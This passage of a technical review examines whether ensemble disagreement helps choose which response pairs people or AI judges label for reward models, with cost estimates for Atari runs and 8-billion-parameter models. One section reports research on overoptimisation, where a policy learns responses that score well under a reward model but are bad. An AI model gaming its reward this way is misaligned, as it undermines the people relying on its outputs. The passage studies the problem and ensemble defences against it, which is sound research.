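Uncertainty sampling failed even though the model's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that it was right about 70% of the time when it gave an answer a probability of 70%. A prediction near 0.5 often meant that people were split over the two answers. Gleave and Irving suggest that this noise in the labels varied so much from pair to pair that it masked the uncertainty that more labels could remove.

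Selecting pairs by variance should have avoided this problem, and they considered several reasons why it didn't help. The ensemble might estimate epistemic uncertainty poorly. The estimates might be good, but the acquisition function might use them badly. Or the pairs might all be about equally informative, in which case no selection rule could do much better than choosing at random.

To check the estimates directly, the researchers trained one model on the full set of human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. They used this oracle to label a smaller set of pairs for training a new ensemble. They measured the ensemble's error on each pair as the divergence between its predicted probabilities and the oracle's, then ranked the pairs by error and by disagreement and compared the rankings.

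The rank correlation was 0.25 with three ensemble members and 0.36 with 42, the best result in the study. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in error. Larger models did modestly better. Resampling the labels seemed to help slightly, but the difference was not significant.

Suppose error and disagreement both follow normal distributions, and the system keeps the candidate with the most disagreement out of 16. By a rough calculation, the error on that candidate is on average 0.46 standard deviations above the mean with three ensemble members and 0.66 with 42. A score that ranked the errors perfectly would reach 1.77, so the three-member ensemble gets about a quarter of the possible benefit.

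Gleave and Irving concluded that poor uncertainty estimates largely explained the null result. They thought the acquisition function was an unlikely cause because selecting queries by variance had worked in 2017. That argument relies on their reading of the 2017 curves, which is more favourable than the original paper's.

The correlation may also understate the quality of the ensemble. A good ensemble can predict how large the error on a pair is likely to be, but the actual error still depends on luck. Suppose the true probability for each pair is drawn at random from the ensemble's distribution for that pair, and the variances of two typical pairs differ by a factor of three. The rank correlation would then be below 0.5 even if the ensemble's variances were exactly right. A value of 0.36 could therefore mean that the pairs were similarly uncertain, which would support the explanation that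 they were about equally informative. Gleave and Irving leave this possibility open. All their queries came from one fairly narrow task, and they suggested measuring the best result any selection rule could achieve on it.

They also extrapolated from their results that ensembles of thousands might give adequate estimates. This looks optimistic, because 42 members already provide most of the improvement that a larger ensemble can bring. The formula for the relative error of the variance gives sampling noise of 100% with three members and 22% with 42.

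### Close to the pretrained model, or different from each other

Gleave and Irving's deeper explanation is that fine-tuning trades ensemble diversity for label efficiency. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the reward model stays close to the pretrained model and reuses what that model learned. But ensemble members that all stay close to the same model also stay close to each other, so their disagreement reflects only a small part of the uncertainty the labels leave. Fine-tuning could therefore make it harder to save labels by selecting queries. Gleave and Irving proposed training several smaller language models separately, or building uncertainty into pretraining.

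They did not test this, but Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, later tested the part about diversity. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each size and task. Some pairs of reward models shared their pretraining and differed only in the fine-tuning seed, while others came from different pretrained models and shared no weights.

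The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on new examples similar to the training data. For the largest models on Reddit summaries, mean accuracy was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed more on other data. The researchers generated a set of responses, took the one that one reward model scored highest, and scored it with the others. Reward models with the same pretraining tended to score it highly too, while those with different pretraining scored it significantly lower. This gap did not close as model size increased. For two reward models with different pretraining, the highest-scoring of 16 responses differed more than half the time, both for summaries and for a chat assistant.

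This supports the claim that shared pretraining hides disagreement among ensemble members. It doesn't show that separately pretrained members would choose better queries, because Eisenstein and colleagues used their ensembles to make the reward more reliable, not to choose which queries people should label.

Their results also suggest that the type of pool matters. Disagreement grew as they trained a policy against one of the reward models, because the policy moved towards responses unlike those in the labelled data. Gleave and Irving chose from a fixed set of summaries that resembled the test data, where reward models agree most. An ensemble should disagree more on a pool of responses from the current policy.

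Even five separately pretrained ensemble members shared some errors. Policies trained on their combined scores still wrote overlong summaries when the goal was quality, and overused set formats when the goal was helpfulness. Disagreement sampling is unlikely to select queries that expose these shared errors.

### The same data with more varied prompts

Melo and colleagues used the same two sets of human comparisons as Gleave and Irving, and attributed the null result partly to near-duplicates within each batch.

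Their method, BAL-PM, adds a second term to the disagreement score. The pretrained model turns every prompt into a list of numbers, so that similar prompts lie close together. The system then picks the pair that maximises

BALD score + β [log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1)/d]

Here D(x) measures how far prompt x is from its nearest neighbours in the whole pool, n(x) counts the selected prompts in that neighbourhood, d is the length of the list, and ψ is a function that grows roughly like a logarithm. The term in brackets is high for unusual prompts with few selected neighbours. Each time a pair joins the batch, the system updates the counts, so similar prompts become less likely to be selected. The BALD scores stay the same until the next retraining.

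BAL-PM matched random selection's accuracy in modelling human preferences with 33% fewer labels on Reddit posts and 68% fewer on news articles. Unlike most of the positive results, this one used real human labels. But BAL-PM selects queries for both disagreement and variety, so the result does not show that disagreement alone would have worked.

Redundancy may not be the main reason for Gleave and Irving's earlier failure, because they drew a fresh set of 16 candidates for each label, which limited how often similar pairs could be selected. Melo and colleagues also used a different kind of ensemble, made of small networks on top of a frozen language model, so better uncertainty estimates could account for part of their gain.

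### Asking about responses that might be the best

The most cited positive result uses a rule that pays attention to the predicted reward as well as the disagreement. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, had Gemini Nano, a small Google model, write 100 responses to each prompt, and compared four ways to choose two of them:

- Passive sampling, the baseline, takes two responses at random.
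- Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward model and favours responses with high scores.
- Infomax is disagreement sampling, scored by the variance of the predicted probabilities.
- Double Thompson sampling picks one ensemble member at random and takes its favourite response, then picks another member and takes its favourite. If the two favourites are the same, it tries again.

An example with three members shows how infomax and double Thompson sampling differ. The table gives each member's scores for four responses to one prompt.

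| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| B | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| C | −1.0 | −4.0 | −2.0 |
| D | −4.0 | −1.0 | −2.5 |

Infomax selects C and D. The members' probabilities that a person prefers C are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.62, with a variance of 0.140, compared with only 0.015 for A and B. But every member scores both C and D far below A and B, so an assistant that gives its best response will use neither. A query about which of two ways of falling over is worse has the same problem. Double Thompson sampling avoids this problem and takes little computation. It selects A and B, because the first and third members score A highest and the second scores B highest. The answer may change which response the assistant gives.

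A simulator answered the queries by sampling from its Bradley-Terry probabilities. It was a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on human comparisons. It gave the same answer to a repeated query 62% of the time on average, so its labels were about as noisy as people's. To measure progress, the researchers used the learned reward model to pick the best of 100 responses to each new prompt and estimated how often the simulator would prefer that response to an ordinary Gemini Nano response. They averaged results over five seeds.

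Double Thompson sampling matched what passive sampling achieved with 30,000 labels while using about a tenth as many. Infomax, which selects queries by disagreement alone, did very well in the early rounds but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept collecting information whether or not that information helped to find good responses. Boltzmann exploration, which favours high scores, was the best method they found that used a single reward model, but it also did much worse than double Thompson sampling. The large saving came from combining disagreement with a preference for high scores.

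This success also complicates Gleave and Irving's explanation. The ten members here were small networks on one frozen copy of Gemini Nano, so they had even more in common than Gleave and Irving's did. A penalty kept them from converging by pulling each one back towards its own random starting weights. The researchers checked the estimates by scoring predictions of several answers at once, including repeated answers to the same query. A single reward model predicted individual answers about as well as the ensemble, but the ensemble predicted combinations of answers much better. At least in this setting, members that share a pretrained model can still disagree in useful ways.

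However, the synthetic labeller may have made the task easier, because it followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and its backbone came from the same model family as the learner's. The final test also suited double Thompson sampling, because choosing the best of 100 responses depends mostly on ranking the top few correctly.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a follow-up from Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) also trained the language model on the learned reward. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a simulator built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, their system needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match an offline baseline that used 200,000. But the baseline collected all its comparisons on responses from the original model, while the new system updated its reward model and policy after every 64 prompts. The new system also added a small positive constant to the training signal,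 which stopped the policy from deteriorating late in training. The tenfold saving therefore combines the effects of these changes with the effect of query selection. A fairer baseline for selection is their online system without uncertainty estimates, which picked two of 16 responses at random for each query and already did better than the offline baseline. The thousandfold saving at a million labels given in the abstract is an extrapolation.

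### Pairs with a wide gap in quality

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared the same ideas in a different setting and got a very different ranking. Their pool had one response per prompt from each of 30 open language models, with between half a billion and 671 billion parameters. An ensemble of 20 small networks on a frozen backbone predicted the rewards, and a large Qwen 3 model supplied the labels by scoring responses for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following.

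They tested infomax and double Thompson sampling, along with two new rules that select pairs with a wide gap in quality. Double reverse Thompson sampling draws a plausible score for each response and picks the response with the highest score, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response would beat the other by the most under the most optimistic estimates. In the example above, the two new rules would pair A or B with C or D, although every ensemble member already assigns at least a 96% probability to one response being preferred.

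The researchers used the chosen pairs to train a new reward model, which they tested on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They also used the pairs to fine-tune a language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The next table gives the improvement over the starting model and the judge's average scores out of 5 for the selected responses.

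| Rule | Fine-tuned model, mean of four benchmarks | Reward model | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | +0.046 | +0.278 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.312 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 | 4.71 | 2.11 |
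| Best and worst of all 30, by judge | +0.111 | +0.318 | 4.93 | 1.61 |
| Same two Qwen models every time | +0.137 | +0.100 | 4.55 | 2.92 |

Infomax produced a worse fine-tuned model than random selection did. Its reward model was slightly better, but the difference of 0.019 is just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. Infomax mostly chose responses from small, older models, whose quality is erratic and therefore hard to predict. Double Thompson sampling found excellent responses but compared them with each other, which left little contrast to learn from.

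The two new rules saved the most labels. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, they produced better fine-tuned models than random selection did with 60,000. The average depends heavily on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how much people would like the responses, where the two rules made their largest gains. Without that test, double reverse Thompson sampling still improves the model by 0.083, compared with 0.036 for random selection.

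For reward models, the evidence is much weaker. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated their two rules with five seeds, gains averaged 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the table's figure for random selection. The repeat may have used different settings, but it leaves little reason to expect a large benefit. They also noted that random selection was strong for reward modelling, and took this as a sign that variety matters more there than a wide gap.

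It is also unclear how much of the fine-tuning gain comes from the labels. The method in the last row of the table always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumes the larger model's response is better. It uses no labels, yet it gave the best fine-tuned model. DPO learns from the text of both responses, so a pair can be useful for training even when its label is easy to guess. The method did badly at training reward models, and it did much worse at fine-tuning when the researchers replaced DPO with two other methods. Their own rules stayed near the top with all three fine-tuning methods.

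The comparison also does not isolate how much disagreement contributes to the new rules' results. A simple check would be to pair the responses with the highest and lowest average predicted scores, ignoring uncertainty. If that did as well, a single reward model would be enough. The row in which the judge picks the best and worst of all 30 responses shows a result similar to that of the new rules, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the gap in quality between the paired responses.

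Double Thompson sampling performed best in Dwaracherla and colleagues' study but worse than random selection in Melikidze and colleagues' study, possibly because the two studies used the labels differently. Dwaracherla and colleagues needed a reward model that could find the best of 100 responses from one small model, so queries about the top candidates were useful. Melikidze and colleagues trained new models on the pairs, and these models had not learned what the ensemble had, so they could still learn from comparisons between a good response and a terrible one.

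### Random selection with current models

Wide gaps are harder to find when all the responses come from the model in training, as in online DPO, than when they come from 30 models of very different sizes. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested selection in online DPO with four open models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Its selection rule used no ensemble. The rule first kept the prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable, then took the pairs of responses with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward.

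Judges did not consistently prefer the trained model to its starting point more often when the rule chose the pairs than when pairs were chosen at random. This held with several reward models as judges and with judges from the GPT-5 family, and in some comparisons the rule did worse. It also made each cycle of querying and updating take about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that pretrained models need so little steering that nearly any pair of their own responses is useful for training, so selecting pairs adds little.

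This result is evidence against one selection rule rather than against ensembles in general, and Oh and colleagues say that it may differ for models of 70 billion parameters or more. It does show that choosing pairs with wide gaps does not always work. The pool offers one explanation, and *ActiveDPO* (2025) offers another. Early in training, the reward function often ranks a pair with a large predicted gap the wrong way round, so the label corrects a serious mistake. Later, the prediction is usually right and the label adds little. In that paper's experiments, a gap-based rule did badly in the later rounds. *ActiveDPO* also predicts that active methods will perform similarly when labels are very noisy.

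Oh and colleagues did find one benefit of the selection rule. When they trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to avoid harmful responses, random selection sometimes severely damaged its general abilities. With a safety-specific reward model as judge, its benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points under random selection, with a standard deviation of 15.9 between runs, but stayed within about half a point of where it started under the selection rule. The difference between the two methods was much smaller for the two stronger models they tested on the same task. For a fragile model, choosing pairs carefully may prevent occasional severe losses of ability even if it doesn't reduce the number of labels.

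## What the ensemble costs and when it pays

Reported label savings range from none to about tenfold. Whether a saving justifies the ensemble depends on how much labels and the extra reward models cost, and both costs have changed a great deal since 2017.

### Where the costs fall

Going from one reward model to an ensemble of K members raises several costs, and they don't all grow at the same rate.

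| Cost | Growth with K | Can it run in parallel? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the members | K times | Yes, because the members train independently |
| Scoring the candidate pool | K times | Yes |
| Supplying rewards to the agent | K times if the agent uses the average, none if it uses one member | Yes, but the agent waits for the slowest member |
| Memory | K times if all members stay loaded | No, but members can take turns, which adds time |
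| Labellers' waiting time | K times if members train in turn | Parallel training removes most of the growth |
| Generating extra candidates | None | Yes |

Running the ensemble on parallel hardware takes less time but costs about the same, since renting five GPUs for one hour costs as much as renting one GPU for five hours. In a video game, extra candidate clips require no extra computation because the agent produces them anyway. A language model has to generate every candidate response, which adds to the compute bill.

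Training costs also depend on how often the system retrains. Suppose people answer N queries in batches of b, and after each batch every member starts again from fresh weights. One pass over the labels in every round then processes

b + 2b + … + N = N(N/b + 1)/2

labels per member. For 700 labels, that is 2,800 with batches of 100 and 245,350 with batches of one. Clarke's CartPole experiments favoured fresh weights and batches of one, the most expensive combination. It mattered little for a task that needs about 30 labels, but it would matter a lot for a large network.

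### The slowdown in 2018

Ibarz and colleagues returned to random selection partly because the ensemble slowed the reward-model updates. They did not report the size of the slowdown, but their training schedule shows why extra members would have required a lot of computation.

Their system alternated between running the agent and training the reward model. The agent played for 100,000 steps with a fixed reward model, which then trained on 6,250 batches of 16 labelled pairs, or one pair per agent step. The 2017 system processed about one pair for every ten steps, so each additional member would have needed about ten times as much training per agent step as in 2017.

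A full run repeated this cycle 500 times. When people supplied the labels, they did so about every six hours, or every 12 cycles, so a cycle took about half an hour and a run about ten days. If training one reward model took ten minutes of each cycle, training three ensemble members one after another would add 20 minutes per cycle, or about a week per run.

The choice of agent also increased the computation needed to supply rewards, because the agent learned from stored experience and recomputed the rewards each time it drew a batch. Drawing a batch of 32 every four steps requires at least eight reward evaluations per agent step, compared with one for an agent that uses each step once. Over 50 million steps, that comes to 400 million evaluations for a single reward model and 1.2 billion for a three-member ensemble.

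When the agent and the reward models train at the same time, as they did in 2017, the slowdown makes the agent behave worse instead of delaying the run. If the ensemble members share limited hardware, each one gets through fewer labels while the agent keeps training, so the agent learns from an older reward.

In most of the 2018 experiments, a program answered the queries, so using fewer labels would have saved no money. Choosing queries by ensemble disagreement was slower and did not reduce the number of labels needed, so it was easy to drop.

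### The 2017 Atari run, step by step

The appendix to the 2017 paper gives enough detail to estimate how much computation the three reward models needed in one Atari run. The estimate counts reward evaluations, each of which is one network processing one time step.

Scoring the pool comes first. The run had 5,500 queries, with ten candidate pairs for each, two clips per pair and 25 steps per clip:

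5,500 × 10 × 2 × 25 = 2.75 million evaluations per member

or 8.25 million for three members. Supplying rewards takes more. The agent trained for 50 million steps, and every member scores every step, for a total of 150 million.

Training is larger still. On the researchers' hardware, the reward model processed one labelled pair for every ten agent steps, which comes to 5 million pairs over the run. Each label therefore went through the network about 900 times on average. A pair contains 50 time steps, and training also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much work as the forward pass. Each member's training is then worth

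5 million × 50 × 3 = 750 million evaluations.

| Work | One member | Three members | Share of three-member total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring candidates | 2.75 million | 8.25 million | 0.3% |
| Rewards for the agent | 50 million | 150 million | 6% |
| Training | 750 million | 2.25 billion | 93% |

The estimate assumes that every query had ten candidates and that the rate of one pair per ten steps applies to each member. Christiano and colleagues do not specify whether the rate is per member or shared. If the three members shared it, training would total 750 million evaluations, still five times as many as supplying the rewards. The estimate leaves out the validation checks and the 200 initial passes over the first 500 labels, which add about 2% to training.

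Once the ensemble exists, choosing queries by disagreement adds very little compute. An ensemble that picks queries at random uses 99.7% as much compute as one that picks them by disagreement, while a single reward model uses a third as much as either. The compute can be divided between selection and averaging, just as the 2017 ablation separated their benefits.

### A break-even rule

Let s be the number of labels that selection saves, p the price of a label, and T the cost of training one member over the whole run. Selection pays if

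s × p > (K − 1) × T + S + D

where S is the cost of generating and scoring candidates and D is the cost of delay. If the agent uses the average of all the members, T should include the cost of each member's rewards.

The rule assumes that the alternative is a single reward model retrained just as often. This fits robots and games, where the reward model has to be retrained anyway as the agent changes. With a fixed set of prompts and responses, a team that selects queries at random can collect all the labels first and train once. The ensemble's extra training cost is then K × T minus the cost of that one run, and this difference can be much larger than (K − 1) × T.

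In the 2017 paper, an Atari run took about a day on a virtual machine with 16 processors and one GPU. The machine cost about $700 a month, so the computing came to roughly $25. Five thousand labels took about five hours of work, which cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, or 0.7 cents per label.

Suppose selection had saved 20% of those labels. That would be an hour of work, worth about $7.20, enough to pay for 29% more computing. The $25 presumably already includes three reward models. If so, the ensemble saves money only if the two extra members cost less than $7.20, which puts all three below $10.80, or 43% of the computing bill. The paper does not report their share.

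Whether the ensemble pays for itself depends heavily on wages. At $20 an hour, the same saving would be worth $20, or 80% of the computing bill. Labelling speed matters less. Ibarz and colleagues assumed 750 labels an hour instead of 1,000, which raises the value of the saving by a third. The extra members can also be free if they use spare capacity on a rented machine and do not slow the run down.

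Christiano and colleagues saw diminishing returns to further reducing the number of labels, because computing already cost about as much as non-expert feedback. Even a method that needed no labels would have cut the total cost from $61 to $25.

### A reward model with eight billion parameters

Labels for language models often require more skill than labels for video games, but the reward models are also far larger. The next example uses an ensemble of five separate reward models with 8 billion parameters each. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained one model of this size with two passes over 6,766 human comparisons, so a budget of 10,000 labels is realistic.

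The other assumptions are as follows:

- Labels arrive in 20 batches of 500. After each batch, every member starts again from the pretrained model and makes two passes over all the labels so far.
- A prompt and response together have 500 tokens (words or parts of words), so a pair has 1,000.
- Each query comes from ten candidate pairs, and every pair needs two newly written responses.
- Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and scoring takes about 2. These are common rules of thumb.
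- A GPU sustains 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100.

The price of an H100 GPU on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Renting without a long contract costs more. IntuitionLabs found list prices of $3.99 an hour at Runpod and Lambda in October 2026, and $5.97 for prepaid blocks of time at Amazon. The example uses $4 an hour.

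Over the 20 rounds, each member processes 105,000 pairs per pass, or 210 million tokens in two passes. Its training takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2.1 × 10⁸) ≈ 10¹⁹ operations

which is 7 GPU-hours, or $28. Scoring 100,000 candidate pairs takes 1.1 GPU-hours per member.

Random selection needs 20,000 responses and disagreement sampling needs 200,000, which is 180,000 more. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) generated and scored 12.5 million answers in about 700 hours on A100s, the GPU generation before the H100, or about 18,000 answers per hour. Their language model was smaller than most current ones, but their GPUs were slower, so the two differences partly cancel. At that rate, the extra responses would take roughly 10 GPU-hours.

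The last item is the rewards used to train the policy. Xu and colleagues used about 19,500 prompts with four responses each, which the example rounds to 80,000 responses.

| GPU-hours | One model, random pairs | Five members, chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.7 | 35.0 |
| Scoring candidates | 0 | 5.6 |
| Writing extra candidates | 0 | 10.0 |
| Rewards for 80,000 responses | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Total | 1.1 | 52.8 |
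| Cost at $4 an hour | $4 | $211 |

Disagreement sampling uses almost 50 times as much computing as random selection here, but the difference is only $207. At the lowest and highest 2026 prices, the difference would be $121 and $308. Most of it comes from retraining, because each ensemble member trains 20 times while the random baseline trains once, at the end. Scoring also takes a larger share than it did on Atari, because each label goes through training far fewer times.

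Whether selection is worth its $207 depends on the price of a label. Suppose an expert earns $50 an hour and takes six minutes per comparison. Each label then costs $5, and the full budget of 10,000 labels costs $50,000. Selection breaks even if it saves about 41 labels, or 0.4% of the total, and a 20% saving would be worth $10,000. If less skilled labellers cost 50 cents per label, it breaks even at about 4%.

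At these prices for human labels, GPU costs are hardly a reason to avoid an ensemble, but it is unclear whether selection saves any labels. If the chosen pairs were 5% less useful than random ones, a team would need about 500 more labels to compensate. At expert rates, those labels would cost $2,600, far more than the ensemble.

### Memory and waiting

Memory limits how many members can run or train at once. Stored at two bytes per parameter, each member takes 16 GB, so five take 80 GB, which fills a common data-centre GPU and leaves no room for the text they score. Training takes far more memory because the usual method also stores a gradient and running averages for every parameter. At a typical 16 bytes per parameter, one member needs 128 GB and five need 640 GB, which is all the memory in a machine with eight 80 GB GPUs. A team with one such machine would therefore train the members in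 turn.

Labellers have to wait during training and scoring, which take 40.6 GPU-hours, or 5.1 hours on eight GPUs. If ten experts are paid for that time, the wait costs about $2,500, roughly 12 times the cost of the extra computing. The break-even point then rises from 41 labels to about 550, or 5.5% of the budget. Random selection avoids this delay because the team can hand out all 10,000 pairs on the first day.

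Training the five members on separate machines would cut the wait to about an hour for nearly the same number of GPU-hours. Alternatively, the experts could answer the next batch while the members train on the last one. Nobody would wait, but the disagreement scores would always be one batch out of date, so the next batch might repeat questions that answers to the last one already settled.

GPUs can also sit idle while experts answer queries. Ten experts need about 100 hours to answer 10,000 queries. A team that reserves eight GPUs for the whole period pays $3,200, although the ensemble uses them for only a small fraction of that time. The estimate of $211 holds only if the team can release the GPUs or use them for other work between batches.

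These figures are for five complete copies of the network. Most of the language-model studies with positive results used small members on one shared backbone, which avoids nearly all of the extra training compute and memory.

### When an AI judge supplies the labels

The ensemble can cost more than it saves when another language model answers the queries. If an AI label costs 1 cent, all 10,000 labels cost $100, which is less than the extra $207 for the ensemble. Disagreement sampling could not pay for itself at that price even if it made every label unnecessary. With a 20% saving in labels, it would break even if each label cost about 10 cents.

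The better comparison is with spending the same money on more random labels. At 1 cent per label, plus the cost of writing and training on the extra pairs, $207 buys about 19,000 of them. To break even, the 10,000 chosen labels would have to be as useful as 29,000 random ones, a saving of about two-thirds in the number of labels. Only the most favourable results for language models reach that level.

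Random selection is also faster. The judge in Xu and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, could handle 200 requests per minute. At that rate, it would label 10,000 pairs in 50 minutes, while training and scoring the ensemble takes 5.1 hours on eight GPUs.

An AI label can still be expensive in one respect, which is time during policy training. Xu and colleagues wanted judgements on the policy's newest responses before each update. Four responses per prompt give six pairs, so their run produced about 117,000 comparisons. Sending all of them to the judge would have taken almost ten hours at the limit of 200 requests per minute. They let a reward model answer most of them and sent the judge only the pairs on which the reward model was uncertain. (They measured uncertainty with a single network, without an ensemble.)

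Sending the judge the most uncertain pairs improved accuracy more than sending it random ones. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the reward model alone was right on 87.3% of pairs and the judge on 92.3%. When the judge took the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs, accuracy was 91.6%, compared with 89.1% for the same number of random pairs. On the harder RM-Bench, sending the judge 44% of pairs raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9% with uncertain pairs and to 77.1% with random ones. The benefit for the trained policy was less clear. Its win rate on one benchmark was 29.8% with uncertain pairs and 28.5% with random ones, a difference within the margin of error.

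In this arrangement, the judge's answer directly replaces the reward model's answer, whereas disagreement sampling collects labels to train the reward model. The gains therefore show that uncertainty helps locate the reward model's mistakes, but not how many training labels it would save.

In the same experiments, the judge took longer on uncertain pairs than on random ones, which the break-even rule doesn't account for. When the judge handled 719 RewardBench pairs, the whole test took 540 seconds with uncertain pairs and 361 with random ones. Excluding the 107 seconds that the reward model needed by itself, the uncertain pairs took 70% longer. In a comparable test on RM-Bench, they took 15% longer.

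People may also be slower on pairs that are hard to tell apart. If selection saves a fraction f of the labels but each chosen label costs a fraction h more, the money saved is

N × p × [1 − (1 − f)(1 + h)]

With f = 20% and h = 15%, the saving is 8% of the labelling budget instead of 20%. With h = 25%, there is no saving.

Cheap labels from an AI judge can replace human ones only if the judge is accurate enough. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 88% of RM-Bench pairs overall and on 79% of the hardest group, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. Collecting more labels averages out a judge's random mistakes but reinforces its consistent ones. Where only an expert can tell which answer is right, the cost comparison should use the expert's price. A team can also use both kinds of label, and Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to people.

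### Sharing the bill

A team may train three reward models anyway to average their rewards, as in 2017. Choosing queries by disagreement then adds only the cost of scoring them. In the Atari run, scoring was 0.3% of the reward models' work, so it cost less than 9 cents of the $25, and saving 12 labels would cover that cost.

Exploration is another use. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced RUNE, a method that rewards an agent for trying things on which the reward models disagree. At each step t, the agent receives

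mean of the members' rewards + βₜ × standard deviation of the members' rewards

where βₜ shrinks as training goes on. The idea is that the agent will visit behaviour that the labels have not covered, which also puts more informative clips into the candidate pool.

RUNE builds on PEBBLE and uses the same three reward models to compute the average and the bonus and to choose queries, so the bonus requires no additional networks. One method it was compared with trained five more networks to predict what would happen next. RUNE also avoids the repeated evaluations in the 2018 system. After each update to the reward models, it computes the average and the bonus once for all stored experience and saves them.

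Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on seven robot-arm tasks with a program supplying the labels, using PEBBLE for six of them and a different learning algorithm for the seventh. On every task, the agent with the bonus succeeded at least as often with half the labels as the agent without it did with all of them. On Door Unlock, for example, the agent with the bonus succeeded 80% of the time with 2,500 labels, while the agent without it succeeded 66% of the time with 5,000. But results varied widely between the five runs, and on several tasks the agent without the bonus also did nearly as well with half the labels. Both versions of PEBBLE chose queries by disagreement, so the gain comes from the bonus.

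Coste and colleagues used disagreement for the opposite purpose, to keep a policy away from uncertain responses. A policy that trains for long enough against a fixed reward model tends to find responses that score well but are bad, a problem known as overoptimisation. They compared three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty,

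mean − λ × variance

Suppose three members score one response at 5, 1 and 0, and another at 1.8, 1.7 and 1.6. The first response has the higher mean, 2.0 to 1.7, but the second has the higher minimum, 1.6 to 0. The second also scores higher under the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, 1.7 to −0.3. A single member that wrongly gives a response a very high score can make that response win under the mean, but not under the two cautious rules.

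The experiments used a larger reward model in place of human judgement and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final quality by up to 75% over the average single reward model. With noisy labels, using the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimisation, while the cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for drifting from the original model to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, and the resulting policy was noticeably worse.

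These benefits can justify an ensemble even if selection saves no labels, but they do not always make selection cheap. In the example above, a team that already trains five 8-billion-parameter members once for cautious scoring spends about $22 on training and rewards. Adding disagreement sampling would cost another $189, for a total of $211. Most of the added cost is for retraining the members after each batch, which a team with a fixed set of labels would not do. Using four batches of 2,500 instead of 20 batches of 500 would lower the added cost to about $82, but the team would choose more queries with out-of-date scores.

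Different uses may also need different ensemble sizes. Coste and colleagues found a noticeable improvement from three to four members and little from four to five, whereas RUNE did about equally well with three, five or seven. A shared ensemble has to be large enough for the use that needs the most members.

RUNE adds a bonus for disagreement to encourage exploration, while Coste and colleagues subtract a penalty to encourage caution. The bonus suits training in which people are still answering queries, because an agent that tries behaviour the reward models disagree about produces useful queries, and the answers can correct the reward. Coste and colleagues collected all their labels before training the policy, so no later answer could correct a mistake, and caution made more sense. They left open whether their gains would carry over to a system that keeps collecting labels.

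The exploration bonus and the penalty, like disagreement sampling, miss any error that all the members share.

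## Cheaper ways to obtain disagreement

The five-member ensemble in the last example needed a lot of computing resources because every member was a complete network with 8 billion parameters. Disagreement sampling needs several predictions for each query, but methods that use fewer resources can get them from one network by keeping most of it fixed and varying a small part. These methods work well only if the uncertainty that matters lies in the part that varies.

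The table shows what it takes to get ten predictions per query from an 8-billion-parameter backbone. It assumes the backbone turns each response into 4,096 numbers, called features, which is a common width for models of this size.

| Method | What varies between predictions | Extra numbers to store | Backbone passes per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten full copies | All the weights | 72 billion | 10 |
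| Ten small heads | The heads' weights | 5.4 million | 1 |
| Ten low-rank adapters | Small corrections inside the backbone | 168 million | 10 |
| Dropout before the last layer | Which features reach the last layer | None | 1 |
| Last-layer Laplace approximation | The last layer's weights | 16.8 million | 1 |

### Small heads on one backbone

Melikidze and colleagues pass the backbone's features at the last token of each response to a set of small networks, called heads, that each output a score. The backbone stays frozen, so all the heads receive the same features and differ only in their weights.

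*RewardUQ* (Yang, Stante and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, uses heads with two layers of 128 units and a single output. With 4,096 features as input, one head has

4,096 × 128 + 128 × 128 + 128 + 257 ≈ 541,000 parameters

where the 257 are constants added at each unit. Ten heads have 5.4 million parameters, while ten full copies of the network have 80 billion. Stored at two bytes per parameter, the heads add 11 MB to a 16 GB backbone, and ten copies take 160 GB. The difference in running time is just as large. For a response of 500 tokens, the backbone performs about 8 trillion operations and the ten heads together about 11 million.

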